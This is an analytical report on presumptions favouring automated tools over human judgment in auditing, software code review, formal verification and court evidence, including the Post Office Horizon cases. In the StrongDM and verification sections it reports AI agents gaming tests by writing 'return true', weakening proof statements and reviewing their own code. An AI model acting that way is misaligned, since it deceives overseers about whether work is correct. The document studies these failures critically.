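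The PCAOB thought some auditors avoided analytics software even where it would work better, because they were unsure whether it satisfied the standards. It therefore clarified the rules for auditors who use the software. They must investigate the items the software flags and evaluate electronic information that the client received from outsiders. For the most serious risks, they must also test the details of individual items, because comparing overall trends is not enough. In July 2025, the Center for Audit Quality, which represents American audit firms, told the PCAOB that some firms doubted they could comply with the rule on outside information (CAQ 2025). The PCAOB has since issued a policy statement on implementing that rule.

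Officials can still express a preference without making a rule. In a *Statement in Support of Technology-Assisted Analysis Amendments*, a member of the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, hoped that analytical tools would save young professionals from "outmoded methodologies". An auditor who relies on sampling could reasonably take that as a sign that the commissioner would prefer they use those tools.

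Britain's guidance is also voluntary, and it too places more demands on those who use AI. The FRC expects audit teams to record why they considered an AI tool appropriate for a particular audit, but it does not ask teams that worked without one to record why. The firm in the FRC's hypothetical example goes further. Its teams must check whether the client's data are good enough and whether other work has already reduced the risk of fraud to an acceptable level. If the data are good enough and the risk is still too high, they must use the tool. A team that did not want to use it would presumably have to show that these conditions were not met, so the firm has created a duty to use the tool that the regulator did not impose.

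The reasoning in the FRC's 2026 guidance could eventually support a wider duty to justify sampling. Under the guidance, a firm may use an AI tool that makes more mistakes than the alternatives, provided the overall risk of a wrong audit opinion is lower. Suppose that reading a sample of contracts leaves a 6% chance of missing a material misstatement, while having fallible software read all of them leaves a 4% chance. The firm may then use the software. By the same reasoning, a firm that keeps to the sample accepts the larger risk, and someone could fairly ask why. The FRC does not go that far, and few firms could produce the two percentages.

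The guidance allows for human judgment, but not always for an independent check. The FRC suggests that someone reviewing an AI-written list of audit risks might draw up her own list for comparison, but it does not say she should do so before seeing the AI's version. In another example, AI summarises a company's board minutes, and the auditor must still read the minutes herself. This should catch many mistakes, but if she uses the summary to decide where to focus, she may skim the passage it left out. The FRC warns about automation bias. It also names the loss of human expertise as a risk to firms, but leaves it outside the guidance.

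In August, the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB, 2026) proposed revisions to three standards, including the one on audit evidence, in *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*. The consultation closes on 15 December 2026, and the board aims to issue final standards in the last quarter of 2027 (*Summary Work Plan 2024-2027*, 2026). The IAASB describes its proposals as based on principles and supportive of new technology, and its summaries mention no duty to use AI or to explain working without it.

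In November the IAASB also published the first of four guides to managing the quality of AI tools, as the Institute of Singapore Chartered Accountants reported in *International News*. The IAASB says the guide on how audit teams should use and oversee these tools is due in April or May 2027. Auditors may learn more from it than from the standards about what regulators expect in daily work.

### Usage targets and lower fees

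A firm can put pressure on its auditors by counting how often they use its software. For its *Thematic Review* (2025), the FRC used information mostly from 2024 to examine how Britain's six largest audit firms approve and monitor automated tools. None of the firms formally measured how the tools affected audit quality. Firms that monitored use mainly counted the teams using the more popular tools, typically to manage software licences. One firm compared usage with targets.

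A usage target is a weak form of the presumption that unaided work is deficient. Managers whose teams miss the target will probably have to explain why, but those whose teams meet it don't have to show that the software found anything. If the firm has never measured the software's effect on quality, they can't show which team did the better audit. The FRC encouraged firms to start measuring this effect, and some may have done so since 2024.

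Clients also influence how audits are done, because they pay for them. The PCAOB cites research suggesting that most companies would like lower fees when their auditors use data analytics more. Investors and clients can judge an audit's cost more easily than its quality. An auditor who prefers to test by hand may therefore have to defend the extra hours to the client's finance director, even if the standards allow manual testing.

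Several firms and professional groups told the PCAOB that savings were unlikely, because software, training and data preparation are expensive. One warned that talk of lower fees could encourage firms to cut costs and use analytics badly. Investigating what the software flags also takes time. If a tool flags 300 of 10,000 transactions and each takes 20 minutes to investigate, the team needs 100 hours, compared with 20 hours for a sample of 60. The longer job may well be the better audit, but if the client has negotiated a discount because the firm uses the software, there is less money to pay for the extra hours.

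Smaller firms have fewer audits over which to spread the cost of software. The PCAOB recognised that they could lose business if clients or investors came to expect analytics, even though they were not compulsory. It thought falling software prices would help. Still, a small firm that audits a small company by hand may do good work and lose the client anyway.

### Red flags from someone else's test

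Software that finds a problem helps only if an auditor acts on the warning. In *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors' Professional Skepticism*, Li, Brazel and colleagues (2023) tested whether auditors take a warning less seriously when they did not help design the test that produced it. The *Journal of Accounting Research* published the study in September 2025.

The researchers gave 173 experienced auditors in the Netherlands a hypothetical company with growing sales. Charts of its budget, its industry and its previous results fitted that growth, but another chart showed a sharp fall in measures such as the number of employees and floor space. This pattern can be a sign of invented sales, though a company can also sell more with fewer people and less space. Some participants worked through the steps of developing the charts, while others learned that a colleague had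 made them. Both groups then saw the same charts.

Among the auditors who had helped develop the charts, 54% said more work was needed and raised this with their boss or the company's management, according to NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests*. Only 26% of those who had inherited the charts did so. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to psychological ownership, the feeling that a test is one's own and that one is responsible for its results.

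The researchers tried to remedy this with a memo describing how the colleague had developed the charts and checked the data. With the memo, 34% of auditors followed up, an 8-point improvement that closed less than a third of the gap. Writing such a memo takes little effort and is worth doing. However, the researchers divided the participants among five versions of the task, so the improvement may reflect the choices of only a few people.

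The charts in this experiment were much simpler than an AI tool, and auditors might react differently to a direct alert. But practitioners told the researchers that a central team often runs the tests on full populations and passes the anomalies to the auditors working on the client, who did not design the tests. This will probably become normal as firms centralise their AI tools. A firm that makes such a tool compulsory should also check how often its auditors follow up on the anomalies it finds. It could plant a few known anomalies in training cases and count how many its staff investigate.

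## What replaces human code review once it is seen as the weak step?

Some software engineers want to drop human code review. At most companies, a programmer submits each change to a program as a *pull request*, and a colleague reads it before it goes into the product. AI agents, which write, run and revise code by themselves, can now produce changes faster than a team can read them, which makes the colleague look like the slow and unreliable part of the process.

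Finding defects is only one purpose of code review. Reading a change also teaches the reviewer how that part of the system works, so that more than one person can repair it. Approving a change makes a named person share responsibility for it. If a team replaced human reviewers with a tool, it could end up not understanding its own system and having nobody responsible for it, even if the tool found every defect.

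*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) compared 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects and found that more than 95% of the AI agents' comments pointed out defects or suggested improvements. Human reviewers did that too, but they also asked how the code worked, discussed tests and explained things to each other. About 86% of the conversations started by an agent ended after its first comment.

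### How many defects do reviewers find?

Human reviewers miss many defects. For *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), researchers planted defects in small programs and asked 29 developers to review the code. In one program, the code for converting numbers to base 16 used base 8. The typical review found half of the planted defects.

In another part of the experiment, the developers started with a ChatGPT review that listed, on average, 42% of the planted defects. They still found only half, and they saved no time. They kept most of ChatGPT's comments and tended to concentrate on the lines it had marked. If they had searched independently and then added ChatGPT's list to their own, the combined total could have been about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). The real figure would probably be lower because some defects are hard for everyone. Even so, the gap suggests that seeing the AI's review first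 wasted much of the human effort. The researchers suggest showing it only after reviewers have submitted their own comments. A current model would list more of the defects, but that would not necessarily make people search the rest of the code harder.

People and AI also notice different things. In *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026), researchers had ChatGPT review 240 pull requests that people had already reviewed. ChatGPT suggested about 2.4 times as many changes as the people had, but raised only 10% of the issues they had raised. About 40% of its additional comments were meaningful. So for every 100 issues the people raised, ChatGPT found roughly 90 real ones that they had not mentioned, and someone has to separate those from about 140 comments that were not worth making.

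Developers seem selective about AI suggestions. Zhong and colleagues found that developers adopted 56.5% of the code changes that human reviewers proposed and 16.6% of those that agents proposed. Some of the other 83% may have been right, since it is easier to ignore a bot than a colleague. But the agent suggestions that developers adopted added more length and complexity to the code than the human ones did, which could make it harder to review next time.

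The results are stronger for security. In *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026) tested AI reviewers on vulnerabilities that their employer, Airbnb, had found and fixed in its own products. The best model found 57% of 40 vulnerabilities when given the pull request that introduced each one. Another model found 69% of 49 when it searched the code as it stood just before the fix. With so few cases, the true rates could be about 15 points higher or lower. The figures also don't include false alarms.

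Still, all of these vulnerabilities had reached production, so they had got past whatever checks Airbnb used at the time. An AI that finds more than half of what those checks missed is a valuable addition to them. The test can't show that it would be a good replacement, because it leaves out every vulnerability that Airbnb's reviewers caught before release, and an AI reviewer working alone would have to catch those too.

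### Old code

AI has also found serious bugs in programs that people have reviewed for decades. According to The Decoder's *Mozilla's agentic AI pipeline turns Claude Mythos Preview loose*, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found 271 unknown vulnerabilities in Mozilla's Firefox browser, some of them up to 20 years old. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, up from 76 in March, the previous record.

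In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reported a single run in which AI confirmed and wrote patches for 948 vulnerabilities in Linux, the operating system behind most web servers. Each vulnerability would let someone with limited access to a computer gain more control over it. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,300 per vulnerability. Human reviewers had missed all of them, and it is hard to imagine people finding them at that price.

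However, code can still contain vulnerabilities after an AI stops finding them. On 24 August 2026, Daniel Stenberg, the founder of the widely used data-transfer program curl, wrote that Mythos could find no more vulnerabilities in it and that OpenAI's security tool showed an empty list. Fort (2026), in *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*, reports that his own company's system then sent in 29 reports within days, and that six vulnerabilities were added to the public catalogue of known security flaws. The company, AISLE, sells this service and so had an incentive to publicise the result, but the catalogue entries are public. A project that relied on agreement between the first two tools would have stopped looking too soon.

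AI-written vulnerability reports have moved human work from finding bugs to judging them. In *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, the slides for an October talk, Stenberg (2026) recalls a flood of AI-written reports about functions that did not exist and crashes that never happened. In February curl stopped paying rewards for reported bugs. The reports have since become much better, and curl now uses AI reviewers. But Stenberg thinks AI is "still weak at understanding security context", and each report takes somebody hours to days to assess.

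### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM sells software that controls which employees can use which of a company's systems. McCarthy (2026), in *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, describes how he and two colleagues there have built software since July 2025. Their rules forbid people from writing or reviewing the code. Anyone tempted to do a task by hand is supposed to ask "Why am I doing this?", on the understanding that a model should be doing it instead. Lawyers would call this a conclusive presumption, because no evidence about how well a person reviews code could rebut it.

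At first the team relied on ordinary automated tests, which the agents passed by writing `return true`, code that answers "yes" to every question. McCarthy doesn't say what the code was supposed to do, but suppose it had to decide who may open a company's payroll file. A test checks that Ann, the payroll manager, can open it. `return true` passes that test, but it also lets everyone else open the file.

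Adding a test that Bob from sales must be refused would not be enough, because an agent can write code that admits only Ann, which passes both tests but wrongly locks out her deputy. If the agent can edit the tests, it can also change the expected answer for Bob. A human reviewer would spot a one-line permission check like this in seconds, but this team had ruled out human review.

Instead, the team wrote *scenarios*, descriptions of how a customer would use the product from start to finish, and often kept them outside the code so the agents could not tailor their work to them. One scenario might be that Ann leaves the company on Friday and tries to open the payroll file on Monday. To run thousands of scenarios an hour, the team had agents build working copies of six outside services, including Slack, Google Docs and the login service Okta. Simulated users could do things in the copies that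 would be dangerous or impossible in the real services.

These copies have at least one outside check. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, quotes Jay Taylor, the engineer who created them, as saying that he aimed for full compatibility with popular libraries that programmers already use to connect to the real services. StrongDM's agents did not write those libraries, so a copy that works with them probably behaves like the real service for the functions the libraries use, though it could still be wrong elsewhere.

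The team scores the result by *satisfaction*, the share of all scenario runs that would probably satisfy the user. An AI does much of the judging. Suppose that in 20 of 1,000 runs a former employee can still open a file because he never logged out. A good judge would score the software at 98%, which looks reassuring but hides a serious security hole. If the judge and the coding agent both assume that closing an account also ends any open session, the judge may accept all 20 runs and give a score of 100%. Running the scenarios again would repeat the mistake.

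The main objection in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) is that the builder and the inspector may share blind spots, and that more varied tests cannot fully remove that risk. Research on correlated errors between models supports the objection in general. How much it matters at StrongDM depends partly on who thinks up the scenarios. StrongDM's *Factory* reserves human effort for specifying what the software should do and correcting the system as a whole. If an engineer invents the case of the employee who never logged out, she adds a judgment that the agents did not supply.

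McCarthy gives no figures for how many defects reach customers, or for how StrongDM's earlier, human-reviewed software compared, so outsiders can't tell whether the factory is better or worse than what it replaced. The team could estimate how much its judge misses by asking outside engineers to review a random sample of code that scored well, but its own rule forbids that.

According to the Stanford analysis, it is also unclear whether the engineers, the AI provider or the company would be liable when such software fails. Customers who learned exactly how a vendor had built the software would have no standard for judging the process. Contracts still contain the same "as is" disclaimers as when people read every line. Agent-written code may well be better than human code, but the greater concern in the analysis is that nobody will know how to repair it, because engineers will have stopped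 reading code years earlier.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, visited the team in October 2025 and was impressed. He compares the hidden scenarios to hiring an outside testing team, which is expensive but works well, and he thinks the factory may show one possible future. The team was building security software, which was what he least expected anyone to build from unreviewed AI code.

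Willison's main reservation is the cost. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts that at $20,000 a month and says the methods would interest him far less at that price. That is $240,000 a year, enough to pay a full-time human reviewer in most places, though it also pays for writing the code. McCarthy's spending benchmark, like audit firms' usage targets, measures how much AI a team uses, not how good its work is.

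### Employers, volunteers and the burden of explaining

Some employers ask staff to justify working without AI, though few forbid it. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the e-commerce company Shopify, told staff in a memo that teams must show why they cannot do a job with AI before asking for more people. That August, Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said on a podcast that he had fired engineers who, without good reason, had not started using AI coding tools.

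Neither rule stops people from reviewing code, but Shopify's makes it harder to hire reviewers. Suppose a team's agents double the code it produces, and its engineers can no longer read it all carefully. Before they can ask for another colleague to help with reviews, they have to show that AI could not do the reviewing. Few teams keep records that could show this, so the team will probably end up with an AI reviewer or hurried human ones.

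Some volunteer projects put the burden on people who use AI. In 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux, voted to forbid contributions made with AI tools. QEMU, a program that lets one computer imitate another, adopted a similar rule in 2025. QEMU's contributors must certify that they have the right to submit their code, and the project doubted that anyone could do so for AI-written code. This objection is about responsibility, so it would apply even if the code had no defects.

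Volunteers also have a practical reason to be strict. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) points out that having an AI report a plausible problem takes little effort, but responding to the report takes a maintainer a lot of time and work. Maintainers who had to disprove every such report would run out of time. It is fairer to ask the person who used the AI to provide evidence, such as a test that makes the program crash. Mozilla's own system runs test cases to confirm what the AI has found. A total ban is harder to defend now that AI finds so many real vulnerabilities, since attackers will not follow it.

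Actual practice is less tidy than either kind of rule. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, examined 33,596 pull requests that AI agents had submitted to popular projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. About 61% had no recorded review. Of those that did, 59% were reviewed only by AI. In total, people took part in reviewing about 16% of the agents' pull requests. People may have read others without commenting, which would have left no record.

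The same projects were not much more careful with people's code. In projects that received both kinds, people took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the human ones. The comments differed more. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' code were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix something, compared with under 2% on human code. A company that counts human comments as evidence of oversight would therefore include many in which nobody was assessing the code.

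Agents may also end up reviewing themselves. Zhong and colleagues found 928 review conversations that agents had opened about agent-written code, and in 94% of them the same agent had written the code. These conversations were a tiny part of the reviews they studied, but a team that requires "a review" without saying who should do it could satisfy its rule this way.

### Proof instead of review

A mathematical proof is a different kind of replacement because it does not rely on anyone noticing a mistake. In *formal verification*, someone states precisely what a program must do, and a proof shows that the program does this for every permitted input. A small program called a proof checker examines each step. Kleppmann (2025) argues in *Prediction* that this suits AI well because the checker rejects any step that the AI gets wrong. He would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people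 review it.

Ordinary testing cannot give the same assurance as a proof. One common method, *fuzzing*, runs a program on huge numbers of semi-random inputs to see whether any make it crash. But an input of only eight bytes can take about 18 quintillion values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years. A proof can cover every value because it is based on how the program works.

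Until recently, such proofs took experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how its researchers and the company Theorem had Claude prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that other programs use. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Claude also found and patched bugs, some of which had gone unnoticed for years.

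The researchers started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests. Each test runs part of a library on some input and passes if that part finishes normally. The researchers turned this condition into a property of the compiled program, the version that a processor runs. The property is that for any input under 64 megabytes, the program will exit without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Claude wrote the proofs, and a checker called Rocq confirmed them. The proofs are far too long for anyone to read, but nobody needs to read them as long as the checker and the property are right.

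The guarantee is strong but covers only 239 test programs, each running as a single thread on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V processor. Most servers and many laptops use x86 processors, which are harder to model. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) presents what Leip believes is the first published proof that covers a complete x86 Linux program of a common type, so the restriction to RISC-V may not last long.

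A bigger limitation is that a program can avoid crashing and still do the wrong thing. The payroll check that consists only of `return true` never crashes, so it could be proved crash-free. To rule it out, someone has to correctly state another property, such as that only current payroll staff may open the file.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a post on the blog kirancodes, describes using Claude to attack lean-zip, a compression program that AI agents had written and proved correct. After 105 million test runs, Claude had found no memory errors in the program's own code, which is impressive for this kind of software. But it did find two bugs that the proofs didn't cover. One was a memory error in the underlying system that runs Lean programs, which the proofs relied on. The other was in the part of lean-zip that opens archives, which crashed when given a file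 that claimed to be impossibly large.

One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing data and then decompressing it gives back the original, for anything under a gigabyte. Lean-zip does compress files, but the theorem doesn't require the compressed file to be any smaller, so a program that left every file unchanged would also satisfy it.

Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that a proof checker can't establish whether the mathematical model matches the real program or whether the stated property is what people want. When an AI writes the model, the property and the proof, it can get the first two wrong and the proof can still pass. They describe researchers who asked Claude to model part of a real database system called Etcd. Claude returned what was essentially a textbook description of the method Etcd uses,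 which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd itself.

Their example of a badly stated property starts with 3ˣ = 5, which means that 3ˣ⁺² is 9 × 5, or 45. Researchers gave an AI the false claim that it is 51 and asked for a formal version. The AI restricted *x* to non-negative whole numbers. But no such number makes 3ˣ equal 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false claim became provable. A checker would rightly accept the proof, and anyone who saw only the result would think 51 was the correct answer.

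Anthropic and Theorem avoided much of this risk. They worked from the compiled program, so no AI had to rewrite the code in another language, and they took their properties from existing tests. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement until it is easy to prove. Fixing the property in advance and not letting the agent change it removes that incentive. StrongDM takes the same precaution when it hides its scenarios from its coding agents.

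Where a good statement of the property exists, proving that the code satisfies it is better than having a colleague read the code. A proof that rules out a whole class of defects is more reliable than a reviewer who misses half of the planted ones. A person still has to read the statement, which may be a page long instead of thousands of lines, and judge whether it is what the users need. That person must know what the software is for, and the task may be harder than reading code because it requires noticing what is missing.

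Many important rules are never written on that page. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) is about bugs that break unwritten rules for how a program should behave. Automated tools rarely detect these bugs because nothing crashes. AI can help find them too, and the simplest of the four methods the researchers tried worked best. But if nobody has decided whether an employee who resigns on Friday should still be able to open the payroll file over the weekend, neither a proof nor an AI reviewer can settle that for them.

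## What do earlier cases of preferring the computer show?

Courts have preferred a computer's work to a person's before. In England and Wales, prosecutors relied on the Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, to convict hundreds of people over money that was often never missing. In American civil litigation, judges came to accept software for sorting documents that lawyers used to read one by one. This did far less damage, partly because lawyers could still check the software by reading a sample of what it had rejected, while people accused on the basis of Horizon's data had almost no way to check it.

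### From proving the computer right to proving it wrong

Sub-postmasters run local post office branches. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a computer system that recorded each transaction and calculated how much cash and stock a branch should hold. If the branch held less, the Post Office generally expected the sub-postmaster to make up the difference, and it prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting.

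When Horizon arrived, English law still made a computer-produced document inadmissible unless the prosecutor could show that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. The prosecutor also had to show either that the computer had been operating properly or that any fault had not affected the document. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reproduces the rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

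The rule was less demanding than it sounds. In 1993 the House of Lords let a store detective vouch for a shop's tills because she was familiar with how they worked, though she was not a computer expert. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, concluded in 1997 that section 69 "serves no useful purpose", according to the Law Gazette. The Post Office had also wanted the rule removed because prosecutions could fail on its technical requirements.

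Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999. Once the repeal took effect in 2000, courts presumed that a computer had been operating correctly. In principle, a defendant only had to raise a genuine question about whether the software might not have been working, and whoever relied on the evidence then had to prove that it was. The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

### Disproving a shortfall

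One Horizon fault was named after Dalmellington, a village in Scotland. In 2015 a sub-postmistress there transferred £8,000 in cash to another branch. When the screen did not clear, she pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times, so the accounts showed £24,000 that did not exist.

To explain such a discrepancy, a sub-postmaster would need a record of which keys she had pressed and how the software had responded. She could count her cash and keep her receipts, but Fujitsu, which ran Horizon, held the detailed logs. She could not request them, although the Post Office could. Fujitsu's staff could also change branch accounts remotely, but the Post Office denied for years that this was possible, which made it hard for defendants to ask for records of those changes.

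Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey, did challenge Horizon at her trial in 2010. Her lawyers asked repeatedly for more data, and her expert had to work with the limited material they obtained. Shortly before the trial, the Post Office learned of a fault that had affected dozens of branches using the newer version of Horizon, but it did not tell the defence. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution. The jury convicted Misra of stealing about £74,000, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant.

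Many others never tested the evidence. Jo Hamilton, a sub-postmistress in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office charged her with theft. She later told Computer Weekly that the accused should not have to prove the computer wasn't working, and that "the prosecution should have to prove it was."

According to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters on Horizon evidence between 1999 and 2015. Legal Cheek's *Legal presumption in spotlight* gives a similar figure for prosecutions, so the number of convictions is approximate.

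A civil case against the Post Office finally exposed the faults. The 555 claimants, most of them sub-postmasters, obtained technical records that individual defendants had lacked. In December 2019 the High Court judge Peter Fraser found that the original Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that bugs in it and its successor had caused false shortfalls. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including those of Hamilton and Misra. It held that the Post Office had failed to investigate Horizon's reliability or disclose what it knew, and had "effectively sought to reverse the burden of proof". In 2024 Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute.

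A computer can be right nearly all the time and still be poor evidence of theft. Suppose 10,000 branches each produce 12 monthly accounts, and the software creates a large false shortfall in one in every 2,000 accounts. It is right 99.95% of the time, but it produces 60 false shortfalls a year. If theft by sub-postmasters causes another 60 large shortfalls that year, half of the total are false. A court that knows only the 99.95% figure will badly overestimate how likely a defendant is to be guilty. A hospital can make a similar mistake if it relies on its AI's overall accuracy when the AI and a doctor disagree.

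Restoring the 1984 rule might not have saved Misra. The Post Office could have asked a Fujitsu engineer to say that Horizon was working, and at her trial one said roughly that. Large programs always contain some faults, and most appear only in particular circumstances, so a general assurance that a system works is weak evidence that one branch's accounts were correct in a given month. Access to the logs and the list of known faults would probably have helped her more than a different burden of proof.

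### The presumption today

The government was slow to reconsider the presumption. In May 2022, a year after the Court of Appeal's judgment, the justice minister James Cartlidge said there were no plans to review it because it had "wide application" and was rebuttable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Admissibility of Evidence* (2022).

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether the presumption was still suitable. It proposed limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of fraud detectors, and excluding text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. If Parliament simply restored section 69, the 1984 rule, prosecutors might have to prove that a phone was working before showing a jury a text message. Probable Futures, an academic research project, told the ministry that both section 69 and the presumption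 were outdated, partly because police and prosecutors now use AI systems whose outputs are only probabilities.

The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and in September 2026 the ministry's website still showed no outcome. Meanwhile, members of the House of Lords tried to change the law. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 in February 2026. In March she proposed a narrower version, which would have abolished the presumption and admitted computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was satisfied that it was reliable.

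Lord Arbuthnot, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters for years, told the House that the minister seemed to prefer changing the rules of criminal procedure. He also described a letter in which she had compared other countries. In France, for example, digital evidence must be shown to be reliable and unaltered, and German systems must pass formal tests before anyone relies on their output. He observed that these countries' criminal courts were still functioning. According to Parallel Parliament, Chakrabarti then withdrew her amendment. It also records that Baroness Kidron had asked how an accused person could make a case "without having proper access to the system". A new burden of proof would not by itself give the accused that access.

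The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record its concern about "potentially severe consequences" if prosecutors had to establish in every case that a computer worked. The committee approved draft changes on hearsay and direct evidence from computers, for ministers to discuss with the peers who had spoken in the debate. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which it made in June and which mostly took effect on 5 October, did not change the rules on computer evidence. Nearly seven years after Fraser's judgment, courts in England and Wales could still presume that a computer had worked correctly.

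American rule-makers have been hesitant too. In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised a proposed federal rule on machine-generated evidence and decided to study it further instead of recommending it now (*Report to the Standing Committee*, 2026).

### Finding relevant documents

American judges had a different reason to trust computers. In a civil lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents, and a large company may have millions of emails to search. Law firms used to pay teams of lawyers to read them, often after a keyword search had reduced the number. In *technology-assisted review*, lawyers label a small number of documents as relevant or irrelevant, and software uses these labels to sort the rest.

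Many lawyers regarded manual reading as the standard for judging other methods. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack tested this view in *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient Than Exhaustive Manual Review* (2011). They used results from a 2009 research exercise in which teams searched emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company, for documents on set subjects. *Recall*, also called sensitivity, is the share of relevant documents that a review finds. *Precision* is the share of the documents it selects that are relevant.

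| Subject of the search | Recall, with software | Recall, manual | Precision, with software | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid commodity deals | 78% | 76% | 91% | 5% |
| Deals under one accounting standard | 67% | 80% | 88% | 27% |
| Financial forecasts | 87% | 25% | 69% | 13% |
| Keeping and destroying documents | 76% | 37% | 84% | 26% |
| Fantasy football and betting | 76% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
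| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

The software-assisted teams did better on average, and they had people read only about 2% of the documents. Their advantage is much clearer in precision than in recall, since manual reviewers found more of the relevant documents on two of the five subjects. The manual reviewers did particularly well on fantasy football, perhaps because it is easy to recognise in an email.

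The comparison probably overstates the software's advantage somewhat. Grossman and Cormack chose two teams whose results they expected to be good evidence for it, and Cormack belonged to one of them. A senior lawyer ruled on whether a document was relevant only if a team appealed against the first reviewer's decision. The results show that a good team with software can beat ordinary manual review, but not that every product will.

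### Permission without compulsion

In *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), women who had worked for a public relations firm accused it and its parent company of sex discrimination. Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review to search about three million emails, in what he believed was the first such decision by a court. He cited Grossman and Cormack and called it a myth that manual review was the gold standard.

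But he expected the software to be checked. The defendants had agreed to show the other side the documents they used to train it, including irrelevant ones, unless they were legally privileged. They would also check a random sample of 2,399 documents the software had rejected. The women's lawyers still objected that the plan set no clear standard of reliability. Peck thought it was too early to settle that, and left them free to object again once there were results.

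In 2015 Peck wrote in *Rio Tinto v. Vale* that courts would allow the software whenever the party producing the documents wanted it. He also warned against holding it to a higher standard than keyword searches or manual review. Lawyers who chose the software no longer had to justify it in principle, as they had three years earlier.

The next year, in *Hyles v. New York City*, Peck had to decide whether to make the city use technology-assisted review. Pauline Hyles, a city employee suing for discrimination, wanted it to, but the city preferred keyword searches. Peck agreed with her that the software was generally cheaper and better, but he ruled for the city because the party that holds the documents is usually best placed to decide how to search them, and its search has to be reasonable, not perfect. He thought that refusing the software might one day be unreasonable, but wrote that "we are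 not there yet."

A judge who was convinced that software did better still declined to impose a duty to adopt it. The ruling did not test manual reading alone, because the city planned to use software to search for keywords. But it recognized that a method can be better on average without making the alternatives unacceptable. The same distinction applies to the duties that lawyers now debate for doctors.

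### Reading what the software rejected

In an *elusion test*, lawyers read a random sample of the documents the software discarded to estimate how many relevant ones it missed. Suppose the software sorts 100,000 documents and discards 90,000. Lawyers read the other 10,000 and find 6,000 relevant ones. They then read 1,500 of the discarded documents, picked at random, and find that 15, or 1%, are relevant.

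If 1% of the whole discard pile is relevant, the software missed about 900 documents. The review therefore found 6,000 of about 6,900 relevant documents, a recall of 87%. Because of sampling error, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 500 to 1,500, which puts recall between 80% and 92%. At a minute per document, the sample takes 25 hours to read, compared with 1,500 hours for the whole pile.

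The method is older than this kind of software. In 1985 David Blair and M. E. Maron studied lawyers using computer searches to find documents about a train accident in California. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents. Blair and Maron sampled the documents that the searches had not returned and estimated that the true figure was about 20%.

In an elusion test, the lawyers look directly at what the software rejected. This avoids the main weakness of comparing two readers' finds, which is having to assume that people and software make independent mistakes. But the result depends on how accurately the lawyers read. If they recognise just 60% of relevant documents, close to the average for manual review in the Enron exercise, the 15 they found imply 25 in the sample and 1,500 in the pile, and recall falls to 80%. If they instead wrongly call 0.5% of irrelevant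 documents relevant, about seven of the 15 will be mistakes.

Lawyers who know that the software rejected every document in the sample may also read it less carefully. The firm can reduce this risk by mixing in some documents the software selected and not telling the lawyers which are which.

The test, like an auditor's random sample of invoices, will also probably miss a single crucial item. It measures how many relevant documents are missing but not how important they are, so it suits a search for thousands of routine emails better than a search for one confession.

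### How far the comparison goes

The document-sorting software was given the benefit of the doubt while people could still find its mistakes. The documents remained on file, a few lawyers could read a sample in days, and a judge could order more checks if the results looked poor. In the Horizon cases, there were also records that could have exposed the software's mistakes, but the accused, who had the strongest reason to check them, had the least access. The Post Office had the records but little reason to look for mistakes as long as courts presumed the software was right.

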